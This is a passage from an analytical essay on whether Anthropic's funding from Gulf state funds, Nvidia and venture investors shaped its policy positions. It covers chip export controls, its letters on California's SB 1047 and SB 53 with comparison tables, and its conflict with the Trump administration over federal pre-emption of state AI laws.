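Sixteen months later, Anthropic itself decided to seek money from Gulf states. Dario Amodei explained the decision to staff in a Slack message, which *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates to 20 July 2025. *Wired* obtained the message, and other outlets quoted its report at length. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though Amodei accepted that this would "enrich dictators".

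Amodei argued that advanced models were expensive to develop. He thought investors in the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" available, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Anthropic's founders believed their mission required leading models, so he argued that turning the money down would harm the mission as well as profits. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

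Amodei distinguished between sharing profits with these governments and giving them control. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reported that he wanted any investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company.

Amodei also explained how this plan could fail. Potential investors in future rounds would have "some soft power", he wrote, and Anthropic would find it a bit harder to resist their other requests. He worried that the largest sums might not be available without concessions. According to The American Bazaar, his answer was to take whatever Anthropic could get without concessions and refuse if the investors asked for more.

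A purely financial contract does not solve this problem. In a hypothetical case, a state fund invests $1 billion in September and tells Anthropic that it may invest $5 billion in February. In December, Anthropic's policy staff draft a letter opposing chip exports to the fund's country. The September contract allows the letter, and nobody from the fund calls about it. But the managers who must approve it know that it might cost Anthropic $5 billion, and that the money might go to a competitor that stays silent.

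Amodei wrote about this kind of pressure before a Gulf fund first appeared in an Anthropic funding announcement. His message is good evidence that he expected future funding to give investors influence, though seeing the danger clearly may also help him resist it.

Amodei also cited competition, describing a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gain an advantage by moving closer to Gulf governments. Kurko noted that a state-owned Emirati group was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had joined President Trump's tour of the region in May, while Anthropic was absent. Amodei wrote that because the industry had no common position, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company".

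This is a reasonable account of Anthropic's incentives, but it could justify almost any concession. If a competitor accepted Gulf money in return for staying quiet about chip exports, then by the same reasoning Anthropic should do so too. The only safeguard was Amodei's intention to refuse such conditions, and the message as reported did not mention the board or the Trust as another.

### Which funds invested, and what they received

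Six weeks after the message, Anthropic (2025) announced its Series F round and named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) among 22 investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, took a larger role in the next round, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February. MGX's founding partners were Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42. Anthropic (2026) listed MGX again in May. GIC and Temasek, which TechNode Global described as Singapore's two state funds, also invested.

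| Round | Total raised | Gulf funds named | Singaporean funds named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | QIA | GIC |
| Series G, 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA | GIC (lead, with Coatue), Temasek |
| Series H, 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX | GIC (co-lead), Temasek |

Anthropic did not say how much any of these funds invested, but MGX's reported gain implies a minimum size for its stake. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the stake had gained about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November. MGX would need about 206 million shares to make that gain even if it had paid nothing for them. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) valued the company at just under $1.8 trillion at that price, counting shares it has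 yet to issue. That makes 206 million shares about 1.1 per cent of Anthropic, and MGX's stake must be larger because it did pay for its shares. GIC's holding may be larger still, since CNA's headline calls it one of Anthropic's largest investors.

None of the three announcements mentions a board seat for a state fund. The known directors leave no room for one either.

The funds' voting rights are less clear, because the announcements do not say what kind of stock they bought. MGX has at least a few votes, because it bought more shares in the IPO. Zinner listed the seven buyers of non-voting stock in the private sale, and none was a state fund. The funds' votes hardly matter now that the founders hold a majority of the general vote.

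Based on the public evidence, the investments were roughly as "purely financial" as Amodei had wanted, but that did not remove the soft power he described. Anthropic raised $108 billion in these three rounds within nine months, so whenever one round closed, the next was only months away.

The funds also wanted access to Anthropic's later funding rounds. MGX's spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had helped it keep an attractive average price. A fund that quarrelled with Anthropic over a policy letter might have lost its place in the next round, at a time when the valuation was rising from $183 billion to $965 billion. By 2026, a fund's threat not to invest would probably have worried Anthropic less than in July 2025, because so many other investors were willing to invest.

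### Chip exports before and after the money

Anthropic had clearly stated its position on chip exports before it sought Gulf money. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set worldwide controls on advanced AI chips and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power companies could build in the middle tier, Tier 2, which included the Gulf monarchies and Singapore. The law firm Jenner & Block described the rule as partly a response to Saudi and Emirati interest in American AI exports. Companies from the most trusted countries could get permission to exceed the caps, but had to keep 75 per cent of their AI computing power in those countries.

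The rule therefore limited the data centres that Gulf governments hoped to attract. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, says that the company "strongly supports" the rule and asks the government to keep and strengthen it. It mainly cites competition with China and chip smuggling. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published the next day, says that export controls are essential for national security and prosperity.

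Trump rescinded the framework two weeks later, on the day he landed in Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Anthropic kept arguing for controls. It welcomed much of the AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July, three days after Amodei's message to staff, but said that "strict export controls" remained a crucial next step.

Amodei's clearest statement on China after state funds first invested in Anthropic came on 20 January 2026. QIA and GIC had been investors for more than four months, and the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. In a Davos interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei called this a big mistake and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He had not softened his position on China. Three weeks later GIC led the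 Series G round, MGX co-led it and QIA invested again, so his remarks did not drive the state funds away.

But these funds may not have minded Anthropic's stance on China. A ban on selling chips to China does not stop anyone from building a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and it might even leave more chips for Gulf buyers. It also handicaps Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which benefits Anthropic's shareholders. The stance probably fails the first part of the test for the state funds, since it did little or no harm to their interests.

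A stance on chips for the Gulf would be a much better test. MGX has reasons to care about chip supply beyond its stake in Anthropic. Varghese reported that it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, bought a data centre company with partners, and announced plans for up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France. In April 2025 Anthropic supported a rule that capped computing in the Gulf. Its July statement called for strict controls but did not explicitly call for that rule's return, and Amodei's criticism in January was about China. Neither shows whether Anthropic would still have supported limits on Gulf data centres after taking Gulf money.

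Anthropic maintained its stance on China at least until January 2026. These statements are too general to show whether it maintained, softened or stopped voicing its stance on the Gulf, and they do not cover the period after February 2026, when MGX had become a lead investor. A dated letter from that period about a particular export licence for the UAE would be far more informative than further speeches about China.

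### Nvidia as a harder case

Amodei's remarks at Davos were a more serious test, involving a different investor. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia, whose sales he was attacking, was a major investor in Anthropic. Nvidia would lose revenue directly if the government took his advice. It also still had money to pay in, since the Series G round in February included part of an investment that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced earlier.

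Amodei thus publicly criticised Nvidia's business while Anthropic was waiting for some of Nvidia's money. Nvidia paid, and bought more stock in the private sale of November 2026. This is better evidence of independence from funders than anything involving the state funds. It meets the first and third parts of the test, since the stance was costly to an investor and Anthropic kept it.

It is unknown whether Nvidia pressed Anthropic to change its position. The position more likely survived because Amodei had long held it himself than because of Anthropic's governance. He had argued in a 2024 essay that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The Trust had elected only two of the five directors at the time. One trustee, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, would plausibly have supported export controls, but there is no public sign that the trustees had to defend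 the stance against anyone.

### A new rule about funders

Kurko called the decision to seek Gulf money an about-face. It certainly changed whose money Anthropic would ask for. If the message is as reported, the need for capital influenced the decision, because Amodei gave that need as his reason and wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

The change was narrower than it sounds. Anthropic became willing to solicit money from Gulf governments, and to do so more than once, but an Emirati company had already become a shareholder through the FTX sale. The exclusion reported in 2024 covered Saudi Arabia, and Anthropic named no Saudi fund in any of the three rounds, so it may never have dropped that rule.

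Anthropic was still calling for strict export controls in the same week that Amodei defended taking Gulf money. This is what one would expect from a company trying to keep its funding separate from its policy work, though some readers may find it hypocritical. The reversal on Gulf money still gives reason to doubt how firm Anthropic's other commitments are. Amodei would have preferred to keep his earlier position, but he gave it up because it had become too expensive, and no part of the company's governance is known to have resisted.

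Evidence about financing from state funds or suppliers can establish who had leverage over Anthropic, when, and how badly the company needed their money. It can also make some explanations unlikely, such as an investor using a board seat to block a letter. It cannot show what an investor said in private, or what Anthropic would have told legislators if the money had come from someone else.

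## The California bills SB 1047 and SB 53

Anthropic's letters about two California bills, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, show in unusual detail what the company told legislators. Google and many venture investors objected to SB 1047, so readers can compare Anthropic's requests with what some of its funders wanted.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. The version the legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), listed the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against, including mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

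SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model, explaining how it would test the model and control the risks. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to find out whether their customers planned to train a covered model.

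If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million, on top of any damages.

Wiener cited investor pressure as one reason for the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), he told legislators that nobody knew who would run AI companies in five years or "what kind of profit pressures those companies will face". A company's managers can drop a voluntary safety policy if they give in to their investors, but they would still be bound by a law.

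### What Anthropic asked for in July 2024

The state Senate approved an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. On 23 July, while the bill awaited a decision in the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) sent the committee's chair a seven-page letter headed "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, signed it. Anthropic wrote in the letter, "We will not support the bill as it currently stands."

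Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core". It thought that developers of the most advanced models should have a safety protocol, that the public should know how the protocol works, and that companies should have a reason to make it effective. It also wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks without regulation.

Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July version, a developer's tests had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe, and the developer had to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The state could sue for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for this, because researchers were still working out which precautions were effective. It cited its own Responsible Scaling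 Policy, which sets out the safety measures it applies as its models become more capable. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

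Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could not fine a developer for failing to test whether its model can help people make biological weapons, even if all its competitors ran such tests. But if a terrorist later used the model to make such a weapon, the victims could cite the omission as evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Anthropic accepted that courts should not hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist's plans, but argued that AI developers are different because they can train a model to refuse to help.

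Deterrence works less well when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. A developer worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can lose only $20 billion, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the worst disasters. Deterrence also has little effect on managers who think a catastrophe is impossible. Anthropic wrote that such sceptics could ignore the risk "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would also endanger the public.

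Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the bill.

### Which requests the legislature granted

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text and with Nathan Calvin's summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the changes as a response to companies, academics and open-source developers, so others may also have asked for the changes Anthropic requested.

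| Anthropic's request | Granted? | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Partly | Reserved the main penalties for actual harm or imminent threats, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes | Listed it as relevant but not conclusive |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly | Abolished it, but gave its main duties to an existing agency overseen by a nine-member board |
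| Drop uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Yes | Removed the section |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | No | Kept the section |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and leave out contractors | Mostly not | Still covered contractors' staff and dangers that broke no law, but simplified contractors' duties |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes | Removed the penalty of perjury |
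| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the new agency | Yes | Required publication, with the full text available to the attorney general on request |
| Ask for less exact descriptions of tests before training | Partly | Required records of specific tests before release instead |
| Set a cost threshold for modified models of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly | Set it at $10 million |
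| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly | No longer named deletion as a remedy, but did not mention secure storage |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm and exclude authorised military uses | No | Kept the category and added no such exclusion |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | No | Kept 72 hours |

The legislature granted about a third of these requests in full and entirely or almost entirely refused about another third. Anthropic therefore did not get all the changes that would have obliged it to support the bill.

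### The August letter and the veto

Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, a week before the Assembly's final vote. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's proposal. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this".

He praised the bill for making companies adopt protocols and be honest about them, and for tying their liability to the quality of those protocols. He still worried that state rules for auditors could become a new way to dictate safety measures, and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. He also listed the requests the legislature had refused, including those on customer checks and reporting deadlines. But he expected these burdens to be manageable if the state was sensible about them,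 and called the cost of compliance feasible for companies like Anthropic.

Amodei's letter to Newsom assessed the bill favourably but did not ask him to sign it. Its subject line gave only the bill's number and author, whereas the subject line of Dempsey's letter had stated Anthropic's position. Three weeks after Amodei's letter, the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group, wrote to Newsom with "REQUEST FOR VETO" in the heading (NVCA, 2024). Some readers treated Amodei's letter as an endorsement anyway. Campus Technology, for example, headlined its article *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*.

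The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it should have considered whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

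Newsom's objections differed from Anthropic's. Amodei had defended the bill's focus on models that take substantial resources to develop, and Newsom did not mention auditors, court orders or reporting deadlines. Newsom therefore probably did not take his reasons for the veto from Amodei's doubts. A clear request from Anthropic to sign the bill might still have made the veto a little harder, but Newsom was already under pressure from both sides, and there is no way to know whether one more letter would have mattered.

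### Did Anthropic improve the bill or weaken it?

Wiener said that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). On this view, Anthropic knew how safety protocols worked in practice and helped Wiener remove provisions that drew opposition but did not improve safety. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a retrospective by one of the bill's supporters, was also fairly generous to Anthropic, saying that it "dithered" over the earlier version but came out in support once Wiener had taken its feedback into account. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it.

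Critics can point to the bill's weakened enforcement. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the attorney general could no longer sue companies for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That slightly overstates the change, since the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to change its practices. But the loss of early penalties was important, because a developer could save money for years by skipping its tests and, unless its model caused harm or an imminent threat, face at worst an order to start testing.

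Anthropic does not deserve all the blame for this. It had been willing to let the state act against a company that failed to publish its protocol or lied about it, even before any harm occurred. The amended bill apparently imposed no large penalty for failing to publish unless the failure led to harm or an imminent threat, so it was weaker on this point than Anthropic's proposal.

Critics also object to the timing of Anthropic's letters. Anthropic sent the first one five months after Wiener introduced the bill, when the bill had one committee left to pass and its supporters were under pressure to make a deal. In the second letter, sent in August, Amodei blamed the bill's proponents, who he said had underrated the problem of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". He sent that letter in time for its purpose, six days after the amendments and 39 days before the veto.

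The two letters suggest that Anthropic wanted a law on catastrophic risk but preferred one with less enforcement than Wiener had proposed. Less enforcement would have suited both its investors and Anthropic itself, which would have had to comply with the law. The preference was also consistent with the reasons the company gave. Comparing Anthropic's position with what investors were asking for at the time helps to separate these explanations.

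### Where Google, Amazon and venture investors stood

Google objected to SB 1047 in letters to legislators. According to The Markup, Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Reuters story *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* attributed a similar claim to Meta, but also reported that Google had expressed concerns. Google had its own reasons to object, since the bill would have regulated it both as a developer and as an operator of computing clusters.

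Amazon's position is unclear. Its closest known connection to the opposition is the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Amazon and Google, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* reproduces a veto request that the group joined. This is weak evidence of what Amazon wanted, because a company can fund a trade group and disagree with it about a bill. But trade groups also let companies oppose a bill without doing so publicly. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) described Google using the California Chamber of Commerce and another group this way on a different bill.

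The amendments did not satisfy the trade groups. On 23 August, two days after Amodei's letter, the California Chamber of Commerce urged legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) to vote against the bill, which it called "fundamentally flawed". It said the recent changes left most of its central concerns unresolved.

Venture investors were among the loudest opponents of SB 1047. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, described a "chorus" of them, with Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as an especially forceful voice. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would hinder investment in AI. Four days later, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) told the appropriations committee that it could stifle innovation and harm California's economy. The association represents hundreds of firms, and its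 letters do not show what Anthropic's own backers thought.

The most direct known link between this campaign and Anthropic's shareholders is Anjney Midha, then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2024, he urged people in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* to call their Assembly members and ask them to vote against the bill. His profile on the firm's website (a16z, *Anjney Midha*) lists Anthropic among his personal investments but gives no date or amount. If he still held shares that summer, at least one Anthropic investor was publicly campaigning against the bill.

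Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that the law should punish people who misuse a model and not the company that built it. In a joint letter of May 2024, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and nine other groups also argued that liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted developers to share liability for catastrophes. It described this as the core of its proposal, and Amodei praised the amended bill for including it. Anthropic's support for developer liability is the best evidence in the letters that it was not simply passing on what investors wanted.

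Anthropic's position on cloud computing was closer to that of its investors. It asked the legislature to delete the sections on uniform pricing and customer checks, which would have applied to Amazon and Google. Anthropic said that the checks, to which the trade groups had also objected, duplicated federal requirements, and that uniform pricing was unrelated to catastrophic risk and might distort the market. These reasons are plausible, and the pricing rule would also have applied to AI models, which Anthropic sells.

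The checks were probably not very important to the cloud companies. The penalty for breaking the rule was at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. The legislature kept the checks, and Amodei still thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

There is no known public record of an investor contacting Anthropic about SB 1047 or SB 53. However, Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that more than a hundred researchers at leading AI companies, including Anthropic, supported SB 1047. Anthropic's managers may therefore have felt more pressure from their own staff to support the bill than from investors to oppose it.

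### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate advanced AI. Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became a trustee and Anthropic's global affairs chief, was one of the group's three leaders. He joined the Trust four months after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so his role there cannot explain the endorsement.

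SB 53 is mainly about transparency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

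SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill does not require developers to meet a particular safety standard, but they can face penalties for not following their published frameworks.

| Issue | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | Anthropic's request in July 2024 |
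|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | No |
| Exclusion for lawful federal activity | No general exclusion | Yes | Yes, for authorised military and intelligence work |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Enforcement only for imminent catastrophic risks |
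| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No | Not among its main requests |
| Protocol's quality affects liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10 to 30 per cent of training computing costs, plus damages | $1 million per violation | No figure |

SB 53 gave Anthropic most of what the legislature had refused it a year earlier, but not the liability rule, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei had also listed incentives to make safety plans effective as one of three essential parts of any law. He warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval.

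SB 53 does a little more than that, because a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But a company could reduce this risk by promising less, so the bill only partly met Amodei's second condition.

The legislature had also weakened SB 53. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million and protected contractors who reported dangers. The committee attributed the changes to concerns from the bill's opponents. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked for the changes.

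### The endorsement of 8 September 2025

Anthropic took a clear position on SB 53, endorsing it on 8 September 2025, three days after the date of the amended text. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law. It also asked for stronger rules in future, including more detailed disclosure of how companies test their models and reduce risks, but did not ask for the liability rule. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill.

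Anthropic may have accepted a weaker bill because Newsom had just vetoed a stronger one, or because it had come to prefer a law that required little of it. The endorsement is consistent with both explanations. In it, Anthropic criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, repeating its complaint of July 2024. But the liability rule was not such a mandate, so that complaint does not explain why Anthropic stopped asking for the rule.

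One objection to giving Anthropic much credit is that it gave up very little by endorsing SB 53. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Anthropic already published a safety policy and long reports on its new models. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise presented SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for Anthropic, which took in about that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

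Supporters can reply that much of the industry still opposed the bill. The committee's analysis listed the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and three other organisations as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Three of these groups, in a joint letter, called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reported that two senior figures at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had recently warned that state AI laws might violate the US Constitution by restricting trade between states.

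This opposition shows that the endorsement hurt Anthropic somewhat politically, since it put the company publicly at odds with most of the industry's lobbyists. It does not show that the law was expensive for Anthropic. A company that already publishes detailed safety reports can gain from a law that makes less careful competitors do the same. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it wrote that the bill would create a "level playing field".

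The law does place one real constraint on Anthropic, which can no longer stop publishing these documents when publishing them becomes inconvenient. If it significantly changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is close to the protection against profit pressure that Wiener wanted in 2024. A future investor could still press Anthropic to weaken its framework, but the company could not do so quietly. By endorsing the bill, Anthropic helped limit what its investors could later obtain from it, even if those investors did not mind at the time.

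Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It is hard to judge how well the law has worked because the state's first summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and developers' reports on their internal use of models are confidential.

### How the two bills fare on the four-part test

SB 1047 probably meets the first part of the test, cost to investors. Google's letters show that it considered the bill harmful, and venture investors spent months fighting it. The cost to Amazon is less certain. The cloud provisions would have cost it little, so its main exposure may have been through its stake in Anthropic, which would have had to comply.

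There is no known evidence for the second part, pressure on Anthropic. Google and Midha publicly opposed the bill, and Anthropic's managers must have known about at least some of this opposition, but no investor is known to have asked them to act on it.

It is also hard to say whether Anthropic's stance held, because its support was conditional from the start. The company became more favourable to SB 1047 as the bill moved closer to what it had asked for. After the amendments, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's burdens were feasible, contradicting many investors and trade groups. This is modest evidence of independence, because the legislature had not met Anthropic's conditions and the company could easily have stayed silent. The letter evidently did not end Anthropic's relationship with Amazon, which promised it another $4 billion three months later.

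Governance is the least likely explanation for what Anthropic did on SB 1047. Neither letter mentions the board or the Trust, and the Trust had elected only one of the four directors at the time. Amodei had warned the US Senate about catastrophic risks from AI in July 2023, before the Trust had elected anyone. His own beliefs are enough to explain why the company wanted a law, and its experience as a developer can account for most of the changes it requested.

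SB 53 is a weaker test because investors had so little to lose from it. Neither Google nor Amazon appears on the committee's list of supporters and opponents, so Anthropic's endorsement did not contradict any public opposition in their own names. Anthropic had to maintain its position for only about three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The Trust had elected two of the five directors by then, but again there is no sign that those directors were involved.

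Anthropic endorsed SB 53 six days after it announced its $13 billion Series F round. Its managers might have waited until the money was secure because they feared investors' reactions, but the amendments of 5 September and the approaching end of the legislative session explain the date just as well. If internal emails showed that Anthropic decided to endorse the bill in July and held the endorsement back until the round closed, that would suggest that investors influenced its timing, though not its content.

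## Federal pre-emption and the conflict with the Trump administration

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 put it at odds with most of the industry's lobbyists. Its position on federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, brought it into conflict with the White House, which could harm the company far more than the lobbyists could. The federal government buys AI, controls its export and reviews share sales, so this dispute gave investors a stronger reason to want Anthropic to stay quiet.

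### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. States could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, to AI companies. But the bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would have suspended. California could have passed SB 53 and then been unable to enforce it until 2035.

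The moratorium would have given AI developers fewer rules to follow and required nothing from them in return. Lobbyists for Amazon and Google were reportedly urging the Senate to pass it that June. If so, two of Anthropic's largest investors were supporting a measure that Anthropic opposed.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in a guest essay for *The New York Times* on 5 June. He asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He argued that ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world within two. Without a federal law, he wrote, the moratorium would leave the country with no state or national rules.

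In June 2025, Amodei did not object to pre-emption in itself. He accepted that conflicting state laws could burden companies, and suggested that a federal transparency standard could replace them. That standard would have required companies to publish their safety practices, which Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Amodei's essay cannot have decided such a lopsided vote, and many state officials of both parties had also fought the provision. But he took his position almost four weeks earlier, after the House had passed the moratorium and before anyone knew the Senate would reject it.

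### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fears of increasingly capable AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means a company shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by securing rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for the wave of state AI laws.

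If Sacks was right, Anthropic backed state laws because they were good for its business. Investors would then have had no reason to object, and Anthropic's policy stances would not have needed governance to protect them from investor pressure. SB 53 does not fit this theory very well, because its heaviest duties do not apply to the start-ups that Sacks said he was worried about. The law could still help Anthropic against large competitors with less developed safety practices.

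Amodei replied a week later in a conciliatory statement. He praised the administration's AI Action Plan and pointed to Anthropic's defence contract, worth up to $200 million. He also wrote that a uniform federal approach was better than "a patchwork of state laws", which was the administration's main argument for pre-emption.

Amodei conceded nothing on the disputed points. He noted that senators of both parties had voted down the moratorium, and he defended SB 53 by arguing that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. His preference for federal law was already Anthropic's position. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that when the company endorsed SB 53 a month earlier, it said frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level".

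### The executive order and a $20 million donation

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the administration failed twice in 2025 to get pre-emption into legislation. In December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia separately objected to the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to override state AI laws.

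An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the administration called for legislation to stop states from enforcing their AI safety and discrimination rules. Venture capitalists praised the proposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The kind of investors who had funded Anthropic thus tended to favour the policy the company was resisting.

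By then Anthropic had started spending money on the dispute, announcing a $20 million donation to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. The political group supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. A rival political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz had already raised more than $100 million.

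Anthropic announced its $30 billion Series G round on the same day. The donation was less than 0.1% of the round, so it cost the new investors very little. The political damage could have been greater, because the money could help elect opponents of a policy the president wanted. Anthropic evidently saw no need to hide the donation from its funders, although they had already agreed to invest by then. Groups like Public First Action do not generally have to name their donors, so $20 million is a minimum for Anthropic's political spending in 2026.

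### What the conflict could cost shareholders

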